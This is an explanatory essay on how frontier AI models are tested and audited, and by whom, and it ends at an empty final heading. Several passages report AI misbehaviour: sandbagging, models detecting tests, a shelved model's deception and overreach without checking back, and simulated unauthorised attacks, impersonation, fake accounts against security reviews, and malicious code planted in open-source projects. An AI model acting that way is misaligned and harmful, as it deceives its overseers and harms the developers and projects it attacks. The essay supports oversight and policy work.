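# Who Does What in Testing Frontier AI Models, and Who Checks the Outside Evaluators

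## The stages of an evaluation and the organisations that take part

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured assessment of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes those up to a year behind the state of the art. Much of the testing concerns severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. The companies that build the models do most of this work. Outside groups and government institutes also do some, largely because companies volunteer to work with them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

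Government testing is only a few years old. Britain's AI Safety Institute began work in November 2023. Christina Knight explained in a Lawfare interview that its American counterpart grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, although the order did not mention an institute directly. In 2024 several governments linked their institutes in an international network. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

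### Four kinds of organisation

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models and hold the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the training records and the unreleased versions. With each major model, they also publish a system card, a long document that reports their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

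Outside evaluators are non-state organisations separate from the developer. METR, an American non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or covertly pursue their own goals, and in July 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Others, such as Active Site, which runs laboratory trials with human volunteers, specialise in a single method.

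National institutes such as AISI and CAISI are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Their particular advantage is that they can use national security information in a test. Many writers group them with outside evaluators as "third parties", and AISI uses the term for itself.

Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office and California's attorney general, have legal power to require information or action and to impose penalties. They don't have to test anything themselves and can rely on others for expertise. For example, METR gives the AI Office technical assistance.

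### One test, from threat model to monitoring

Testing whether a chatbot can help a person with no laboratory training make a virus, for example, involves eight stages, and different organisations could carry out each one.

| Stage | What someone has to settle | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk and threat model | Who the novice is, and which obstacle AI might remove | Any of the four; institutes can draw on intelligence |
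| Developing the test | Tasks, pass marks, comparison group | Developer, outside evaluator or institute |
| Getting access | Which version of the model, with which safeguards off | The developer grants it; a regulator might require it |
| Running the test | Laboratory, volunteers, grading | Anyone with the facilities, including a contractor |
| Interpreting the result | Whether a difference between groups signals danger | Anyone who can see the data |
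| Deciding what to do | Release, restrict or add safeguards | Developer; a regulator where the law allows |
| Publishing | How much detail is safe and permitted | Whoever holds the results, within any contract |
| Monitoring after release | Whether updates or real use change the answer | Developer; others can retest the public version |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, which Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. A threat model is an account of who might do harm and by what steps. In this trial, it was a beginner working alone in an already stocked laboratory, following steps from reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory. An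 earlier Anthropic trial, described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, examined a different obstacle. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with an unsafeguarded Claude as well. Both trials measure "uplift" in biology, but a result in one is weak evidence about the other. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them.

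Asking 153 beginners to make a dangerous virus would be irresponsible, so Active Site's team developed a harmless substitute. The team gave volunteers goals but no protocols for five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a virus that does not cause disease. It registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of volunteers who completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Staff at six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations.

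The next stage was access to the models. One group used the leading models from those three companies with the safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, turned off. Leaving them on would have made it hard to separate what the model knows from how well the filter works.

The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, and the staff who graded samples did not know which group had produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, so the AI group finished with better tools than it started with. Few evaluations can take this long. AISI described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a middle tier of one to two weeks, and human trials and full expert probing that can take several weeks. It uses the slowest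 tier only when quicker tests have found something worrying or a big jump in capability. To save time, it also writes its methods and a draft report before it receives the model.

The AI group did no better on the main measure, with 5.2% completing the sequence against 6.6% of the internet group. In cell culture the AI group was ahead, 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

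A developer eager to release a model could quote the headline figure, while a worried official could quote the 21 steps. The headline figure is weak reassurance because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but few people finished. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

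The models are also old now. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It admitted some uncertainty and released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic makes such decisions itself, with input from outside evaluators.

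Publication carries a risk specific to this kind of research, because a good account of what helped the novices might help other novices. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed that risk for the Active Site trial and authorised publication. Where commercial secrets are involved, the developer may also have to approve what is published. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked outside assessors for time to fix problems before they publish.

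After a model's release, mostly only its developer sees how people use it. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments as one-off snapshots, and say companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risk. AISI would ideally retest a model when it gets a significant update or a new tool such as web search, or when someone finds a new way round its safeguards. In biology, newer specialised models are another reason to retest, and Hong and colleagues point to some that make far fewer errors in designing experiments and analysing genetic sequences.

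### Black-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than black-box access.

There are many levels of access in between. METR could query a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and read its raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. AISI has asked developers for models without safety training, the ability to train a model further on chosen tasks, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. Access can also include people and documents. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety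 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who thought the terms too narrow.

An evaluator's level of access limits what it can conclude from a result. If a black-box test gets dangerous instructions out of a model, it shows that the model can produce them. A low score is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. Examining the model's internals can help distinguish between these explanations, although the methods are imperfect.

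Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. According to Anthropic's public transparency pages, as reported in the Future of Life Institute (2025) index, outside evaluators use a setting under which the company does not store their content.

### Producing evidence and judging it

The Active Site trial produced new facts, while Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 required weighing facts from many sources. On the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, calls the first kind of work fact generation and the second evidence analysis, and complains that writers on AI auditing often conflate them. He counts the dangerous-capability tests by METR and AISI as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis.

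Many organisations take part in both outside testing and outside review. OpenAI commissions outside tests and also asks outsiders to review its methods. On METR's website, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. METR combined the two kinds of work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

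Buck doubts that one organisation needs to both run the tests and weigh the whole case. The skills differ, and he expects most of the relevant facts to come from the developer anyway, so the people weighing the case will be several steps removed from any single test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They would also let auditors subcontract or form consortia, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. It still matters who chooses the evidence, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's tests can catch a bad inference far more easily than a missing experiment.

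### Evaluations, audits and who pays for them

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. An evaluation might measure how much Mythos 5.1 helps a novice, while an audit could check whether the promised biological safeguards exist and whether Anthropic followed its own policy in releasing the model. The auditor might run evaluations but would also want records and interviews. A company can pass an audit against weak criteria, so Brundage and colleagues insist on meaningful standards. An evaluation does not certify a model as safe, and AISI considers the science too young for such certification. Accrediting the testers is separate from both auditing and evaluation.

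Who assesses a model, and who chose the assessor, also matters. Anthropic's in-house tests are self-assessment. For its trial on acquiring bioweapons, the company had the consultancy Deloitte grade the plans, presumably for a fee, but Anthropic still set the question and chose the grader. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, without being paid or chosen by the developer. Outsiders who grade companies from public information are also neither paid nor chosen by those companies, but they see much less.

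Active Site's trial does not fit neatly into this scheme. No single developer hired the team, but part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up. The forum had no authority over the trial's design, but it had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

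## Criteria for deciding who should do which part

More than one organisation could carry out most stages of a test, and choosing between them is largely a trade-off between efficiency and public accountability. A government body answers to the public and doesn't need developers' business, but it is slow to expand and may lack rare skills. Private evaluators can specialise and grow quickly, but one that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Developers know their own models best but have the strongest interest in a favourable result.

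People proposed ways to split the work before anyone set out criteria. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues suggested that developers should test what models can do, companies that build applications should test how people interact with them, and outsiders should test the effects on society. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, objected that this could look like an attempt to spare developers the consequences of misuse, and wanted outside evaluators at all three levels. Two later groups of researchers, with several members in common, tried to find a more systematic answer.

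### What other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. It splits each audit into three jobs (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and records who does each one. It also rates every industry on four factors that together make up what it calls criticality: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. These ratings use rough proxies, such as Britain's National Risk Register for harm, and the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft for uncertainty.

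| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitivity | Jobs the public body does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | All three |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | All three |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | All three |
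| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Sets standards |
| Radio equipment | Low | Low | Medium | High | Sets standards |
| Companies' annual reports | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Sets standards |
| Risk ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Sets standards |

Nuclear cybersecurity fits the theory well. An accident could be catastrophic, and the information is restricted. Only a few firms run the plants, so even a slow public body can keep up with the inspections. The regulator and the plants' own staff both collect evidence, and the regulator judges it. Radio equipment comes in too many varieties for a regulator to examine every device, so private auditors do most of the examinations. Across the nine cases, Stein and colleagues found more public involvement where criticality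 was high and a few firms dominated the market.

The four regimes in which a public body does all three jobs are also the only four that their ratings put at medium or higher on both uncertainty and verification cost. Severity of harm doesn't predict public testing by itself. A grid failure could be catastrophic, yet the regulator only sets standards, while the European Commission takes part in all three jobs for online platforms, where the harm rating is low. Sensitivity doesn't predict it either, since medical software scores low and radio equipment high. Nine cases with crude ratings can't establish a rule, but a link to uncertainty and verification cost would make sense, because a government can write a standard and leave others to apply it if people understand a danger well and can check for it cheaply.

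Stein and colleagues describe who does what but don't measure how effective the audits are, so none of this shows that the regimes work. They acknowledge that politics and history also influenced who got each job.

### The three-step logic and its answer for AI

Stein and colleagues turned the comparison into three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body should do the audit or appoint a private firm to do it. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standard.

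The next step is to compare efficiency by identifying who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them quickly. A large volume of work that needs no sensitive information favours private firms. The last step is to use the answers to choose a type of auditor: a public body, a publicly appointed firm, a firm that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks, especially when the test needs more than black-box access or involves sensitive information. A private market under public oversight could handle reviews of a company's governance, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. They expect the balance to shift over time, as it did in aviation, medical devices and other fields, where regulators learned from their access to companies, wrote more standard guidelines and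 gradually left more of the auditing to private firms.

The weak point is still the estimate of how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues averaged all their ratings, including some for market concentration, rare skills and public attention, on a scale from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and the rating of securities 1.5. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, or from slightly more demanding than securities to more demanding than nuclear plants. Half of that spread comes from disagreement over harm and sensitivity. Even on the lowest assumptions, AI rates at least medium on uncertainty and verification cost, the two factors associated with public testing in the other industries. The argument for public involvement is therefore a little firmer than the wide range suggests.

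They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public staff. They counted the people who do audits at other regulators and scaled the numbers to the $25 billion American generative AI industry of 2024. The count of about 1,800 in aviation gave an estimate of 600 to 900, the medical device regulator's 1,200 gave 100 to 200, and the 40 or so in nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000. I would not put much weight on these figures.

 

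The nuclear estimate comes from dividing a few dozen staff by the revenue of a very small market. Also, if the AI industry doubles its revenue, it won't necessarily release twice as many models. Stein and colleagues call the estimates rough approximations.

They also sent a worksheet to AI auditing experts, and the 11 responses give a better idea of the work involved. If the risks prove critical, four demanding kinds of test could each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model: expert probing for dangerous capabilities, tests with deep access, studies of human users, and studies of effects on society. Together they come to 40 to 400 person-months per model. A body that tested ten models a year would need roughly 33 to 333 full-time staff for these tests alone, so "hundreds" is right only towards the upper end. Documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people between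 two and eight weeks.

### Four ways to develop a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who should create the tests. Creating a test includes turning a threat model into questions the test can answer, writing tasks, finding ways to draw out a model's full ability, and deciding how to score the results. The paper compares four approaches.

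A national institute that develops a test alone can use classified information, keep the test secure and stay independent of developers, but this approach is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. If the institute brings in contractors, it gains specialist skills and keeps control, but has to do more coordination.

Institutes or developers can instead fund third parties to work independently. Several groups can then try experimental methods and replicate each other's results, though public bodies have less control over quality. Thurnherr and colleagues group both funding sources together, even though developer funding brings back some of the conflict of interest that outside work should avoid.

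Finally, developers can write the tests themselves, either voluntarily or because a government requires it. They have the expertise and access, and the approach is cheap. But they benefit from a test that makes their model look safe, and outsiders may know little about how the developers built it.

### Eight criteria and a two-step sort

Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria in their summary but list eight in the body of the memo. Four of them depend on the risk:

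- **Expertise in the risk.** Even a simple set of questions about viruses may need a virologist to write it.
- **Sensitive information.** Some tests need staff with security clearances. The memo warns against overestimating this, because much biological testing concerns ordinary laboratory troubleshooting.
- **Urgency.** If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest organisation should build one.
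- **Incentives to prevent the harm.** The more important it is to prevent an outcome, the more the test's developer should share that aim.

The other four depend on the method:

- **Access to the model.** Some tests work on any model, while others take repeated work on one particular model. A model with public weights calls for deeper access, because people who want to misuse it can retrain it.
- **Cost.** This includes data, experts and computing power.
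- **Technical skill.** Someone may need to know how to prompt a model well or study its internal workings.
- **Verifiability.** A public body should be able to tell whether someone else's test works, for example from good documentation or a successful replication.

The eight criteria leave out some things that matter, including the diversity of evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts diversity among the main strengths of third-party evaluation, because developers' staff often differ greatly from the people AI harms most. None of the criteria would favour a new group on the grounds that it might notice something the others had missed.

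A government first works out which organisations have the skills, information and access needed to develop the test. It then asks which of them is most suitable, considering speed, efficiency and independence. Independence matters more when the risks are more serious. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask whether it would notice a fault in that organisation's test, and how long that would take.

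### Three worked cases

The clearest case is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, using something close to white-box access. Developing it could require classified information, rare skills and extensive access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that institutes and other public bodies should develop such tests in-house. Stein and colleagues' reasoning supports nearly the same conclusion, although they would also allow publicly appointed experts to take part.

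The second case is a biology uplift study that uses only unclassified information and needs subject expertise but little special access. The memo's appendix recommends that public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. In the main text, Thurnherr and colleagues leave the choice more open and assume that such a study would be "relatively low-cost" to develop.

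The scale of the Active Site trial casts doubt on the assumption that designing a study costs less than running one. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks tests from multiple-choice questions up to more realistic ones, which take more money, time and expertise. If cost rules out most small groups, funding "a number of" third parties may in practice mean funding one or two.

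The third case is black-box testing for cyber misuse, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. Expertise exists inside and outside government, and Thurnherr and colleagues judge that much of the necessary information is not classified. As with the biology study, they recommend funding third parties and perhaps requiring developers to contribute.

The US government has since taken a different approach to part of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order that directs national security officials to build a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The order doesn't undermine the memo's point about ordinary black-box tests, which outsiders can still develop. But "cyber" is too broad a category to assign to one kind of organisation. Testing whether a model can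 find flaws in common software may require no secrets, while setting the threshold at which its skills worry an intelligence agency may require them.

### Where the criteria conflict

Thurnherr and colleagues don't weight their criteria, and they say their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every decision. That is reasonable for a short memo, but two people could apply the framework carefully and reach different answers. One might give a biology test to a developer because that is cheap and quick, while the other might choose a university because it is independent.

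The answers for biology and cyber are identical, but the tests differ in verifiability, one of the memo's own criteria. Outsiders can often repeat an automated black-box test on a public model in days, so a developer that wrote a misleading one would run some risk of being caught. Few people could repeat a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Requiring developers to write their own tests is therefore safer for cyber than for biology.

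Urgency and independence conflict when a serious danger is close. The developer will often be the quickest organisation because it already has the model and the staff, but a serious danger calls for someone with no stake in the result. The memo's question about spotting a faulty test partly resolves this conflict. If an outsider can quickly check the developer's test, a government could use it at once while paying for an independent replacement. If nobody can check it, speed is worth much less, because a fast but misleading test could be worse than admitting there is no test.

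Deciding who runs each test one at a time can also leave whole subjects uncovered, and neither framework makes anyone responsible for spotting missing tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2023 that outside evaluators working with frontier developers seemed to focus entirely on extreme risks and neglect other large-scale harms. They proposed an international consortium that would set priorities and delegate evaluations.

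Another problem arises when one institution does everything, because an institute that is independent of developers can still make mistakes, and no one else is checking its work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a system in which no single institution both makes and checks the rules it applies. The classified bioweapons test could easily break that principle, since the institute that designed it might also run it and judge the result, and few outsiders would be cleared to review it. FAS points to a similar overlap in the American cyber process, where the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them.

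### Models used only inside a company

Neither framework includes a worked example for a model that only its developer's staff can use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. During that time, the danger depends partly on the company's own arrangements, such as which systems its AI agents can access and whether anyone monitors them.

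The two-step sort is hard to apply here. A good test needs the unreleased model, records of what it has done, and conversations with the staff who use it. By default only the developer has all of these, so it may be the only organisation capable of running the test. But it is a poor choice on independence, because it wants to keep using the model and outsiders can't easily verify its tests. The decision is also urgent, because staff are already using the model.

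Decisions about who does which part should treat access as something that companies and governments can change. Thurnherr and colleagues mention that outside test developers could work on a company's own servers, and that governments could require companies to share access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The assessments would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the model's alignment. They would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. More outsiders could then do the work, though their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them.

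*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an internal team to supervise frontier models used inside the company and a higher board to make the final decisions. The company could appoint independent experts to the board. That would be close to letting the company select its own auditor, which Stein and colleagues accept only when the risks are well understood and the procedures are standard. Internal use of frontier models meets neither condition.

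Their own division of AI audits is also a poor guide here. They would mostly leave governance and security to private auditors, because other industries have established ways to check them. Monitoring and permissions sound like they belong in that group, but checking the work of AI agents inside a frontier developer is much less routine, and the evidence may be very sensitive. It makes more sense to apply the underlying criteria than to go by the audit's name, and those criteria favour a public body or an evaluator appointed by one.

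The developer would still play a large part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, which are accounts of how harm could occur. Outside evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend them using independent information. For an internal AI model, the developer could write the first risk model and hand over its records, while embedded evaluators chose what to examine. Independent information would be hard to find, because the company initially holds nearly all the evidence about such a model.

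## What developers do themselves and how they respond to outside findings

Developers do some parts of testing because nobody else can. Training a frontier model produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and normally only the developer's staff can test them. The staff can also stop the training, and they have the training data, so they can look for test questions that the model has already seen.

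OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under the company's new rules, automated monitors should alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. An outside evaluator who sees a model once, shortly before release, can't respond that quickly.

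Building safeguards is also the developer's job, since it usually means retraining the model or putting filters around it. A government could set thresholds and decide on release, but developers do both, largely because governments have left these decisions to them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", the company won't deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's top leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

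There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. This became public only through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

Developers also learn things from using their own models that their planned tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This is a good reason to give developers a central role in testing, because they noticed the failures by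 working with the model. But relying on their test results is risky, since an outsider who repeated the original tests would have missed the same failures.

### What outsiders can check in developers' documents

Most public knowledge of this work comes from documents the developers write, of which there are four main kinds. OpenAI's recent publications show how much an outsider can learn from them.

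**Safety frameworks** set out in advance which capabilities would worry a company and how it would respond. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation.

An outsider can check whether a framework's thresholds are specific, who makes the decisions, and whether the company has weakened its promises since the last version. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the five leading companies' updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

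OpenAI's published rule for High models requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but readers can't tell from it what counted as sufficient for a particular model or whether the leadership overruled its advisers. OpenAI's new framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

**System cards** contain mostly the developer's own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. Readers can compare a card with the framework to see whether the company reported the tests it had promised. They can also rerun public benchmarks on the released model, but not tests that used secret questions or an unreleased version. They can't tell which results the company left out.

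*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Such a comparison can reveal missing information about a test's method, but it doesn't establish that the test was good, since a company could describe a poor test in full.

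Developers publish less documentation for AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks for a user. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, only four of which had their own system cards. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testing for 23. A card for the underlying model is only a partial substitute, because the agent may have tools and permissions that the model did not have when it was tested.

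In **risk reports**, a company judges the overall danger from its models, including their use inside the company. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning but need access to check the facts. METR had some access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

**Safety cases** are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. One might conclude that a model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind such a conclusion when it relies on capability tests:

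- The testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task, which is a safer or simpler stand-in, would also fail at the real one.
- The testers got the model to show its full ability.

A careful reader might notice that a test ignored a route to a weapon, but it is much more difficult to tell from a document how hard the testers tried. Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expertise could perhaps justify the assumptions behind a test when the danger is human misuse. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find routes no person would consider or underperform on purpose.

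Barnett and Thiergart want the law to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with expert review, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Publishing and defending the assumptions would make safety cases much easier to check. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who applied the halting rule strictly might have to stop most frontier development.

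### The industry's account of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) most fully states what leading developers want from outsiders. It describes three functions: confirming the developer's results, testing whether those results hold up under different methods, and adding expertise or staff.

| Function | What the outsider does | Main limits |
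|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Reruns the developer's tests, especially surprising or borderline ones | Costly; needs a nearly identical model and exact instructions |
| Confirmation: review of methods | Asks whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to | Misses mistakes made while running the tests |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Follows the argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion | Documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the working system |
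| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Applies methods of its own choosing | Quality varies and experts are scarce |
| Robustness: adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Even experts may miss attacks that people discover after release |
| Supplementation | Helps the developer design or run tests | Is not mainly a check on the developer's claims |

A methods reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles. Replication is most useful when a developer reports that a model falls just below a dangerous threshold, because a small error could change the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, and suggests adding robustness testing for models near or past one.

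The division is sensible, and the forum is frank about each method's limits. But a company can truthfully say it "worked with outside experts" when all of them were helping its own team. Even if those experts greatly improved the tests, they would be poorly placed to confirm them afterwards because they would be judging their own work.

The forum also leaves companies to decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. In its view, assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, and their recommendations inform the developer's decision but don't bind it. The forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes them as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

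### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics object that a developer testing its own models has a stake in the results. Jackson (2026) makes this argument in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, written after OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

It is hard to dispute that developers have an interest in a favourable result. When OpenAI announced the cancellation, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Developers also have reasons to avoid releasing something dangerous, and Jackson acknowledges that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety worries. However, a delay hurts the company immediately, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

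The argument also needs this interest to affect the tests or the decision, which can happen without anyone falsifying anything. A team with a launch date might stop trying to draw out a dangerous ability once the score looks comfortably low, or read an ambiguous result generously. This is plausible, and the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list leave plenty of room for it, but it is much harder to show how often it happens than to show that it's possible.

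A third premise is that outsiders couldn't detect the bias in time. The critics have a strong case for unreleased models because, as Jackson puts it, the public has to take the company's word. Once a model is public, others can test it and may find what the developer missed, but by then people are using it.

Competition makes it harder for a careful company to solve the problem alone. Jackson suggests that Anthropic might take advantage of OpenAI's delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to rush out their own models.

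He concludes that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. His premises make a good case for an outside check, but handing over the decision also requires that a government would judge competently and have better incentives. The premises also don't imply that developers should stop testing. Given the limited access that Brundage and colleagues describe, moving the tests to someone with no conflict of interest but too little information could make the results worse.

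### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a September 28 Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the plan over concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The case is useful because the company's own tests seem to have worked against its commercial interest.

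OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. The news came at a very bad time commercially, a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers.

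So a conflict of interest doesn't always determine a developer's decision, but this case is weaker evidence about how reliable internal testing is in general. In its explanation, OpenAI didn't say how far the model fell short or whether it had released an earlier model with similar scores. Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not a High or Critical capability, so no one could have predicted the decision from the published thresholds. Borderline models that a company releases also attract much less attention than one it shelves.

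Although OpenAI shelved the release, Jackson notes that it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base while it worked on the failings. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Also on September 28, AISI published results from testing GPT-6 Astra in simulations. OpenAI had already released this model, unlike the one it held back after its own staff found bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked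 even targets it had described as real.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

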